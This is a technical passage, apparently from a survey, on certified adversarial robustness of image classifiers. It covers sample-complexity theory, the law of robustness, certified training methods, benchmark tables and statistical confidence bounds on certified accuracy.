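The first network outputs A inside the cube with faces at ±0.316 and B outside it. It needs only two hidden units per coordinate, one for each face, and never misclassifies an input from this distribution. But every class A input is at a corner of the cube, on the decision boundary. A small step from a corner stays in the cube only if it points inwards in all ten coordinates, so a small random step changes the predicted class with probability 1 − 1/2^10, or 99.9%. With probability above 99%, at least 450 of 1,000 training and validation points are unstable in this way.

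The second network has the same architecture and weights, but slightly different offsets move the faces of its cube to ±0.348. It also classifies everything correctly, and every input has a certified Euclidean radius of just over 0.03. Multiplying all weights and offsets by the same positive number changes neither classifier, so the difference between the two sets of offsets can be made as small as we like. Neither training on the loss alone nor adding a penalty on large weights favours the second network. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the score doesn't help either, because the first network's margin at a corner is zero, and dividing it by any Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius of zero.

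A certifier would distinguish the two networks because it could not certify any positive radius at the first network's class A points. This part of the theorem is therefore a good argument for certification.

The limit on certification comes from changing the data. Bastounis and colleagues keep the second network and move k of the class A corners outwards until they lie on its boundary, at ±0.348. The network still classifies them correctly, but an arbitrarily small step can now change its answer there. A new input is one of these bad corners with probability k/2^(d+1). The probability that n training points and m held-out points all miss them is

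(1 − k/2^(d+1))^(n+m).

Their proof allows any k from 1 to 2^d. With k = 1 and d = 10, a future input is unstable with probability 1/2,048. The 1,000 available points are all stable with probability 0.61, in which case certifying all of them would find nothing wrong.

The theorem covers uncountably many distributions only because class B can be spread over its part of the sphere in uncountably many ways. All of these distributions are artificial constructions in which class A is confined to 2^d points, and the proof contains no evidence that photographs are distributed this way.

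### How many points to certify

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk requires certifying the model on datasets that are exponentially large in d. This is correct if the goal is to exclude failure altogether. If there is one bad corner, drawing it with 95% probability takes about 6,100 random points when d = 10, and more than 10^925 when d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image.

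However, the probability that an input in use falls in that corner shrinks just as fast. The exact binomial calculation for held-out data applies to instability as well as error. If 1,000 independent points are all stable, then with 95% confidence the unstable share of future inputs is again at most 0.3%. The true share in the example is 0.05%.

This bound doesn't depend on d, and it holds for every distribution, including the constructed ones. Moving more corners can't violate it, because once seven or more of the 1,024 corners are bad, the chance that 1,000 points miss them all is below 5%. To bound the unstable share below 0.01%, one has to certify about 30,000 points without finding a failure.

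As before, the points must generally be held out, but in this construction training points also qualify because the second network does not depend on the sample.

A low average failure rate doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because once they find the bad corner they can submit it every time. Running the certifier on each input as it arrives would deal with this, because it would find no positive radius there.

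### Why robustness can need more examples

In the cube example, a robust network existed and the only problem was recognising it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust network can take many more examples than learning an accurate one.

Their main result concerns a constructed distribution, the Gaussian model, which has two equally likely classes labelled +1 and −1. An input is its label times a fixed vector θ, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while σ is a constant times d^(1/4). An attacker may change each coordinate by at most r. The robust error is the probability that some permitted change leads to a wrong answer, which is the constant-in-the-ball risk from the first section.

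One training example is enough to build an accurate linear classifier, using the example multiplied by its label as the weights. If d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5, the score for a new input of class +1 has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always positive. As in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the noise in the new input is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights and largely cancels.

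An attacker can prevent this cancellation by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 40,700 because the weights are mostly noise. At r = 0.25, the score falls by about 10,200, enough to misclassify roughly half of all new inputs. Averaging 100 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 0.5 and the sum to about 10,100. The same attack then lowers the score by only 2,500, and almost every input is still classified correctly.

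Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for r up to 1/4, averaging on the order of r²√d examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. When r is below about d^(−1/4)/4, a single example is enough. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a robust error much below one half with fewer than a constant times r²√d/ln d examples.

The lower bound treats θ as random. Given n examples, a new input has a Gaussian distribution centred on a vector z for class +1 and on −z for class −1. If no coordinate of z exceeds r in absolute value, the attacker can shift both distributions to the origin, making the classes indistinguishable to any classifier. The typical size of a coordinate of z is √(n/(σ² + n)), so n has to grow in proportion to σ² to prevent this.

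The growth with d therefore comes from the choice of the noise level σ, which Schmidt and colleagues increase with d as fast as they can while one example still suffices for accuracy. If σ stayed at 1, one example would also suffice for robustness at r = 0.25, for any d. The constants make the lower bound weak at realistic dimensions, since with σ = d^(1/4)/2 and r = 0.25 it rules out robust learning from one example only once d reaches about three million.

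A different distribution removes the gap. In their Bernoulli model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and is slightly more likely than not to match its class. One example again suffices for accuracy, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example. On real images, Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

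### Robust rules outside the class

Some results on robust learning hold for every distribution. The learner knows a class of rules and the regions within which an attacker can move each input, and it must do nearly as well as the most robust rule in the class. An obvious method is robust risk minimisation, which maximises certified accuracy on the training set by returning the rule from the class that is correct throughout the regions around as many training points as possible.

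Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this method can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1, though the class is contrived. The inputs have separate regions around them, and the correct label throughout these regions is A. Each rule in the class labels everything A except a few single points inside some of the regions, which it labels B. No two rules share any of these points, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

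A learner can easily pick a rule that has no flaw near any training point, but the training points don't show which rule also has no flaw near unseen points. For any number of training examples, Montasser and colleagues construct a class of rules for which every learner that must return a rule from the class has, on some distribution, at least a one in seven chance of a robust error above 12.5%. Another rule in the class has a robust error of zero on that distribution. Perfect certified accuracy on the training set doesn't prevent the learner from returning a rule with the higher error.

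A learner can solve the problem by outputting a rule from outside the class. No two rules share a flaw, so at most one of any three answers B at a given point, and a majority vote of the three answers A everywhere. Montasser and colleagues proved that some learner of this kind succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, every distribution and every choice of regions. The number of examples in their bound could be exponential in the VC dimension.

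Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential. Both use a vote among robust minimisers trained on many random subsamples of the training set. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) obtained a robust error proportional to v/n, where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples, when some rule in the class has zero robust error. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved this independently and extended it to the case where no rule has zero robust error. In both cases, the number of examples required is the same, up to constant factors, as ordinary learning needs in the worst case.

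In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out one training example at a time and check whether the vote fails anywhere in that example's region. Every minimiser whose subsample included the example is correct throughout the region. A minimiser can therefore be wrong in the regions of many examples only if its subsample missed all of them, and few subsamples do. A class of VC dimension v also allows only a limited number of error patterns. Together, these facts imply that the vote fails on at most 60v of the n examples when each is left out in turn.

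This is consistent with the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the worst-case number of examples for plain accuracy grows in proportion to d, faster than √d. Robustness in the Gaussian model needs many examples only in comparison with plain accuracy, which needs unusually few there.

The bound is also of little direct use for large networks. A network that can fit any labels on its n training inputs has a VC dimension v of at least n, so 60v/n is at least 6,000%, which is vacuous. The vote may also have to be very large, since Montasser proves that for some classes a learner needs about 2^(v+1) calls to the robust minimiser, however many examples it has.

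Although the flaws in these classes are isolated points, the difficulty can persist under a slightly more forgiving definition. One such definition compares the learner's robust error at radius r with the best achievable at a slightly larger radius. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) proves that learners confined to the class can still fail under this definition, even when the regions are Euclidean balls. A learner that departs slightly from the class can succeed by training one robust minimiser at the larger radius and returning its majority answer in a small ball around each input, much as randomized smoothing does.

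Another relaxation allows errors on a small share of the points in each region. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for some classes, learning under this relaxation needs as few examples as ordinary learning. For the class with isolated flaws, a random point in a region almost never lands on a flaw, but the relaxed guarantee wouldn't stop an attacker who knows where the flaws are.

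### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

Robustness can also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model that closely fits noisy labels on n training points in d dimensions must be steep somewhere unless it has on the order of n times d parameters.

Let V be the average variance of the label once the input is known, so that even the best predictor has a mean squared error of V. Suppose a model's training error is at most V − η for some η above zero, which means that it has partly fitted the noise. Then with high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

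L ≥ C · (η/√V) · √(nd/p),

where C is a constant. This holds for every such model in the family at once, so no training method avoids it.

The proof uses another union bound. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random, and consider one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, a function that isn't steep takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so either the inputs where it equals +1 or those where it equals −1 have probability below about exp(−d/L²). To fit n random labels, about n/2 of the inputs must fall in that rare set, so the function succeeds with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters, each rounded to a few digits, contains roughly exp(p) functions. One of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

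The 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST have 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. If we ignore the constants, a model with one parameter per image must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. This lower bound falls to about 7 with a million parameters and to 1 with 47 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments in a discussion they call highly speculative. Assuming that digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they predicted that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by another team, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. These estimates depend heavily on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure reliably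 for this purpose.

The law requires isoperimetry, the condition that functions with a small Lipschitz constant stay close to their mean. Specifically, a function with Lipschitz constant L must differ from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy this, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that the condition improves on Hoeffding's inequality only when L is below √(d/c).

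*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption and proves a law for every distribution on a bounded set, but its lower bound is proportional to √(n/p), without the factor d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) recovers the full √(nd/p) for inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian, provided that p, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most about 61n. For images, this condition fails long before p reaches nd. When it fails, the bound is proportional to n√d/p, and Peter proves that for some distributions this weaker rate is the true one when the model is far larger than the dataset.

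Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the result from squared error to a wider family of losses. This family includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which is the negative natural log of the probability given to the true class. Their general bound is smaller by a factor equal to the number of outputs, but they also derive a stronger one for cross-entropy.

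The original law also assumes that the parameters aren't extremely large, and Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this assumption for two-layer networks with ReLUs or other piecewise linear activations. Large weights don't break the law in these networks because bends along different planes can't cancel out. The gradient of the final function therefore changes by at most 2L at each bend, where L is the function's Lipschitz constant, however large the weights are.

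The law requires label noise. If every label were a smooth function of the input, a small model might fit the data perfectly without being steep. Even with noisy labels, the law does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

A large Lipschitz constant does not imply small certified radii at the training points, because it describes only the function's steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small.

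A smooth fit to the training data doesn't imply good predictions on new points. To show that about nd parameters are enough to fit n points in d dimensions smoothly, Bubeck and Sellke build a function that stores every training input and places a smooth bump of radius 1 around it, whose height is the point's label. With 60,000 random training points on a unit sphere in 784 dimensions, any two are almost certainly more than 1.2 apart. Every training point then has a certified radius of at least 0.2 for its own label, even if the labels are random. A new random point is also almost certainly more than 1.2 from every training point, so every bump is zero there and the function gives no information about the point's class.

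## Experiments comparing certified accuracy on training and unseen data

Bubeck and Sellke's function of smooth bumps has a large certified radius at every training point but gives no information about new points. Trained networks can show a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained two networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-10. They trained for 3,000 passes through the 50,000 training images, without the usual random crops and flips. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a Euclidean radius of 1, about seven times the usual benchmark radius of 36/255. Both networks had much lower certified accuracy on test images than on training images at every radius.

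These networks were therefore large enough to be certifiably right on 50,000 images. Prach and Lampert point out that this doesn't show they are large enough to do the same on the whole distribution.

### Training on an upper limit

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss at the training points. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the largest loss within distance r of each training point. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for two classes equals ln(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the true class's score minus the other class's score.

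The score of the earlier network with two ReLUs can be read as the lead of class A. At the input (0.6, 0.2) the lead is 0.4, so the loss is 0.51 if A is the true class. Within a radius of 0.18 the lead can fall to 0.04, which makes the worst loss 0.67. Interval propagation only proves that the lead is at least −0.12, so its upper limit on the loss is 0.75. Certified training changes the weights to lower this limit. Once the limit is below ln 2, about 0.69, the proven lower bound on the lead is positive and the training point has a certificate.

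Adversarial training runs an attack on each training point and lowers the loss at the altered input the attack finds. This loss is a lower bound on the worst loss, and in this example it is at most 0.67. Verifiers can rarely certify the resulting networks.

Wong and Kolter (2018) trained networks on upper bounds from a linear relaxation, and Gowal and colleagues used bounds from interval propagation the same year. Interval training was unstable at first. Kaulen and colleagues describe how researchers stabilised it by raising the radius from 0 to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data while gradually shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

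Newer methods aim between the two limits. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − w) · (loss at the attacked input) + w · (interval limit on the loss),

which is 0.71 in the example if w is 0.5. SABR propagates intervals through a smaller box placed around the input that the attack found. Neither number has to be a true upper limit on the worst loss. This does no harm, because a sound verifier checks the finished network afterwards. The best value of w depends strongly on the radius. For CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, De Palma used 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

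### Why loose intervals train better

Linear relaxation has consistently trained worse networks than interval propagation, even though it proves tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier work.

One reason training works much better with interval propagation than with tighter relaxations is that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous. Training takes many small steps, each of which relies on small changes in the weights having small effects. Suppose the sum entering a ReLU lies between −0.51 and 0.49. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with whichever line fits its graph more closely. Here that line has slope 0, so the lowest value allowed for the unit is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the range to between −0.49 and 0.51, CROWN switches to the line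 of slope 1, and the lowest value allowed drops to −0.49. With interval propagation, the same change leaves the lower end at 0 and moves the upper end from 0.49 to 0.51.

The other explanation is that training changes the network as well as the bound. Training on interval bounds produces weights for which those bounds are fairly accurate, while training on other relaxations doesn't have this effect. The looseness of interval bounds on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to their looseness on a network trained with them. But forcing the network into this form lowers accuracy, which is why newer methods often give the interval loss little weight.

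### Certified accuracy on the training images

Certified-training papers rarely report certified accuracy on training images. De Palma, Melis and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues all give their main results for test images. Prach and Lampert's comparison provides direct evidence, and their second experiment shows how wide the gap between training and test images can get. They reduced each CIFAR-10 image to the 16 directions in which the images vary most. A Lipschitz network reached 97% certified accuracy on the reduced training images when trained without crops and flips, and 64% when trained with them. An ordinary convolutional network, which didn't have to be robust, fitted at least 99% of the reduced training images but classified only about 43% of the reduced test images correctly, which suggests that most of the 97% certified accuracy would not carry over to new images.

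For other networks, ordinary accuracy on the training set limits the gap, because certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) gives the necessary figures for SortNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, its ordinary accuracy was 53.4% on test images and about 4.2 points higher on training images. Its certified accuracy at radius 8/255 was 39.7% on test images. Certified accuracy on training images was therefore at most about 58%, so the gap was at most about 18 points.

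Prach and Lampert's networks can be certified on nearly all of their training data but fail to generalise, whereas SortNet already fails on much of its training set. The different radii partly explain this gap, since an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74.

### Accuracy given up, robustness missing and proofs missing

Melis and colleagues' results allow a finer breakdown on test images. Their method, AD-CERT, uses distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, here an adversarially trained network of the same design. The student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities the teacher gives the clean image, and a weighted interval loss makes it easier to certify. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. "Withstands attack" is the share of images that the student classifies correctly after AutoAttack,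 a standard set of attacks.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher, ordinary accuracy | Student, ordinary accuracy | Student, withstands attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

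On CIFAR-10, the student's ordinary accuracy is 9.5 points lower than the teacher's at the smaller radius and 19.9 points lower at the larger one. The total loss of accuracy is greater, because the teacher has already lost some in order to withstand attacks. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) also found, across several datasets and kinds of perturbation, that networks trained on relaxations did worse than adversarially trained ones on both clean and attacked inputs.

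Attacks lower accuracy by another 10.8 points at radius 2/255, and these are real failures of robustness. The remaining 3.3 points are images that AutoAttack couldn't break and the verifier couldn't certify. Some of them may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, so at most 3.3 points are robust but uncertified. At radius 8/255 this limit is only 0.9 points, so a perfect verifier would hardly improve certified accuracy there.

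The teachers withstood attack on most test images, but verifiers could certify almost none of the images they checked. Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 teacher withstood attack on 72.4% of the test images at 2/255, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma's teacher withstood attack on 73.3% of the whole test set, but a similar check on 500 images certified only 1.2%.

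The table does not show the drop in certified accuracy from training to test data, because every figure is for test images. The drop is included in the figures for misclassified images and successful attacks, but it is not shown separately. Measuring it would require certifying the training images too. This would take a lot of computation for networks that need branch and bound, but a Lipschitz network needs only one ordinary pass per image, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

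### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, training for longer often makes test results worse. A large gap between training and test results doesn't by itself imply this. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) cites Rice and colleagues' (2020) finding that adversarially trained networks lose robustness on test images unless training stops early. It adds that such overfitted networks also certify worse on CIFAR-10, especially at larger Euclidean radii. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, find this overfitting surprising because it mostly doesn't occur in ordinary training. They offer a theoretical explanation and a modified loss to prevent it.

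Certified training seems to overfit much less. Altstidl and colleagues compared the best certified test accuracy during training with the final value, and the difference was always below half a percentage point. All four designs they tested limit the Lipschitz constant, so this is weaker evidence about networks trained with interval bounds.

### More images, real and generated

Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the total computation equal. Each doubling of the number of images added about five percentage points of certified test accuracy at radius 36/255. Certified accuracy also rose with the amount of data on MNIST and CIFAR-100, though it changed little when it was near chance or near 100%. Extra computation on the same images helped much less.

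Real images are limited, so Altstidl and colleagues added between one and ten million images to the training data, generated by a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. At the Euclidean radius of 36/255, certified accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.1% for the largest version of LOT, a Lipschitz convolutional network. At the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, it rose from 36.5% to 41.8% for a version of SortNet.

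Networks with the widest gap between ordinary training and test accuracy gained most from the generated images, which largely closed that gap. An experiment with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, was consistent with this. Without generated images, removing dropout widened SortNet's gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered its certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, SortNet reached 41.7% without dropout, slightly more than with dropout.

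SortNet still misclassified 45% of test images after the gap between its ordinary accuracy on training and test data was closed, so it must also have misclassified a large share of its training images. More images of the same kind alone are unlikely to fix that.

It is unclear how much generated images help compared with real ones. Adding a million generated images to the original 50,000 makes the dataset 21 times as large, or about 4.4 doublings. At five points per doubling, this should add about 22 points, but LOT gained only about 4.5, and increasing the number of generated images from one million to ten million made little further difference. Prach and Lampert, however, found that their trend continued when they added generated images. The two teams used different networks and training schedules, and Altstidl and colleagues found that longer training had the most consistent effect when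 they used generated images, so the disagreement may come from training time as much as from the images.

LOT's gains came mainly from classifying more test images correctly, with similar certified radii. SortNet's gains came from larger certified radii, which grew for misclassified images as well as correctly classified ones. Higher certified accuracy can therefore come with larger certificates for wrong answers.

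### Features too small for a robust classifier

Prach and Lampert offer an explanation for why robust classifiers need so much data. They construct a problem in which each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign always matches the label.

A classifier can be accurate by using only that sign, but a tiny change erases it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule from examples. It can do no better than chance on combinations that aren't in the training set. With only 23 coordinates, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training points cover at most 1.2% of them. No algorithm can then average a robust accuracy of more than 50.6% over all possible rules, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule. The number of examples needed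 for robust learning grows exponentially with d, much faster than the √d in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model.

Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly. They then put back the 16 strongest directions, which are easy to fit robustly but generalise badly. On this dataset, ordinary accuracy was 86%, but robust accuracy was only 35%.

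This shows that small features carry enough information for ordinary classification but are of little use for robust classification. It doesn't show that networks trained on complete images rely on these features, or that the features account for most of the gap between training and test data. Establishing that would require showing that the gap changes as the small features become more or less informative while everything else about the images stays the same.

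Good performance at the training points also doesn't guarantee robustness around them. Melis and colleagues trained a student model to match a robust teacher's probabilities on clean CIFAR-10 images only. The student's ordinary accuracy was 89.9%, slightly above the teacher's, but it withstood attack at 2/255 on only 30.7% of test images, compared with the teacher's 72.4%. A student trained to match the teacher on attacked images instead withstood attack on 73.6%.

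### Tuning and the best current results

Certified training has many settings, such as the training radius, how fast it grows, and w. Kaulen and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons partly reflected how carefully each team had chosen these settings, so they tuned four methods with the same automated search, running 300 trials per method on each benchmark. They also compared the methods across the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, instead of comparing one network per method.

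The older methods performed better than their reputation suggested. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, a 2020 method that combines CROWN with intervals reached 60.9% certified accuracy, up from a previous best of 57.1%. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 67.6% to 76.3%. At 8/255, plain interval training matched the newer methods with 35.4% certified accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy was somewhat lower. The newer methods have a clear advantage at small radii. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 30.7% certified accuracy, compared with 21.6% for plain interval training.

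The highest certified test accuracies in these studies are:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 99.25% | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.00% | 98.52% | Interval training, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% | 79.21% | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.78% | 54.75% | SortNet with generated images (Altstidl and colleagues) |
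| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.67% | 39.75% | MTL-IBP, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) |

At 8/255, the best ReLU network is AD-CERT at 35.84%, half a point above interval training, a method from 2018.

De Palma's distillation method, CC-Dist, trains the student network to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer instead of its class probabilities. Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. At 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy by about a point, and any change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error.

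Melis and colleagues then compared the two distillation methods using the same teacher and settings. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of test images (65.1% in their main results) and CC-Dist 59.8%. But De Palma had reported 64.6% for CC-Dist, so the choice of teacher and settings seems to account for most of that difference. AD-CERT's average gain over the best published figures for ReLU networks at the time was 0.37 points across CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. De Palma's 95% margins for CC-Dist on the same three benchmarks are between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

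Researchers in this field also commonly tune their settings on the test images, as both De Palma and Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge, so the test set no longer counts as held-out data. For one network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 images gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For the best of 300 networks fixed in advance, the union bound raises the margin to 2.1 points. Even that margin isn't strictly valid for an automated search, because it chooses later settings based on earlier results.

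Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of tuning on the test set by tuning on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set instead. At 2/255, every set of trade-offs was worse than the one from tuning on the test set. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. They may be right, but if the networks trained only on the remaining 40,000 images, part of the drop comes from having less data. At Prach and Lampert's rate of five points per doubling of the training data, removing 10,000 images would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points.

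### Other seeds and other images

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* examines a different source of error, the random seed used in training. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed, stopping each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then tried to certify 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, they certified an average of 54.3% of the images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds, compared with 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy.

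Le and Cao repeated the experiment on identifying frost on Mars, where the standard deviation of certified robustness reached 11.8 points. They compared these figures with the largest gains claimed in eleven papers, none of which reported confidence intervals. Those gains ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points.

The warning about confidence intervals is fair, but the comparison overstates the problem. The 11.8 points is the highest of six figures for Mars, one for each radius, and the other five are between 4.9 and 6.3. More importantly, these networks were trained in the ordinary way, while most of the eleven papers study networks trained for robustness. De Palma's six runs per benchmark imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points or less for certified training. Altstidl and colleagues likewise put the effect of seeds and other small adjustments at about 0.5 to 1 point.

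The MNIST figure is large partly because certified accuracy falls steeply at these radii, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A difference of 0.001 in a network's typical certified radius is enough to change its score by about 30 points. The time limit may also matter, since some seeds may produce networks that are harder to verify but no less robust.

Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the seeds' scores on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 on Mars frost, depending on the radius. They take this to suggest that certified robustness may not generalise to new images. However, with ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. With 50 images per half, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the standard deviation between the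 Mars seeds at five of the six radii. The weak correlation may therefore mean only that the seeds were about equally good. Every image also came from the test set, so the experiment doesn't measure how much certified robustness drops from training to test data.

High certified accuracy on one benchmark is also a weak guide to performance on different images. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested networks on MNIST digits with added corruptions such as stripes. Certified training gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on every corruption except changes in brightness, but the networks with the highest certified accuracy weren't consistently the most accurate on corrupted digits.

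Certified accuracy on a subset of a benchmark can be misleading if the subset isn't a random sample. De Palma certified 32.6% of the first 500 TinyImageNet test images for one student model, but 27.9% of all 10,000. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, certified accuracy was 5.6% on the first 500 images and 14.0% on the full set, a difference far too large to be due to chance if the 500 had been sampled randomly.

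## Studies that combine certificates with random sampling

De Palma's results on the first 500 test images were a poor guide to the full test sets because those images weren't a random sample. A random sample supports a guarantee about unseen data, and the simplest such guarantee can be calculated in one line.

### Confidence limits on certified accuracy

Suppose a team finishes training a network, then draws 10,000 labelled images independently from the distribution of interest and runs a certifier at radius r on each. The network is correct and certified on 60% of them. Each image either has this property or lacks it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies just as it does to errors. It gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points, so with 95% confidence the network is correct and certified on at least 58.8% of the distribution. The exact binomial calculation raises this bound to 59.2%.

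The limit also bounds error under attack. If an attacker changes each randomly drawn input by at most r, the network misclassifies at most 41.2% of them on average, whatever the attack. But the limit doesn't identify which inputs are vulnerable. The rate applies to unseen data because the images were sampled at random, but each certificate covers only the points near its own image.

One sample is enough to bound certified accuracy at all radii at once. Each image gets a score equal to its certified radius if the network classifies it correctly, and −1 otherwise. Certified accuracy at radius r is then the share of images that score at least r. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error across the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius, with the same one-sided margin of 1.2 points. The team can lower the entire curve by 1.2 points and have 95% confidence that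 true certified accuracy is at least that high at every radius.

A user who receives a certificate for a new, unlabelled input may want to know how often certified predictions are right. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 images have certificates and the network classifies 6,000 of those correctly. Accuracy among certified inputs is then 85.7% in the sample and, with 95% confidence, at least 84.3% in the distribution. This bound applies to inputs drawn at random from the distribution, but not to inputs chosen deliberately, since someone could submit only certified inputs that the network misclassifies.

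Randomized smoothing certificates can be false, so results based on them need a small correction. If each certificate has at most a 0.001 probability of being false, subtracting another 0.2 percentage points accounts for the false certificates among 10,000 images, with 99% confidence.

### Adding a verified region to the bound

Walker and Lomuscio try to get more out of verification by using whole regions of the input space. Suppose a verifier has shown that the network is correct throughout some region, and that a random input falls in that region with probability p. Errors can then occur only outside it. For m held-out points, their Theorem 2 replaces Hoeffding's margin with

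B = √(½ · ln[(1 − p + √((1 − p)² + 4pq)) / 2q]), where q = δ^(1/m).

When p is 0, the formula gives Hoeffding's margin, which is 3.9 percentage points for m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Verifying 90% of the probability reduces the margin only to 2.8 points, and about 900 more labelled examples would reduce it by the same amount. Even at p = 1, where the network can't make any errors, the formula adds 2.7 points, as much as Hoeffding's inequality would with twice the data.

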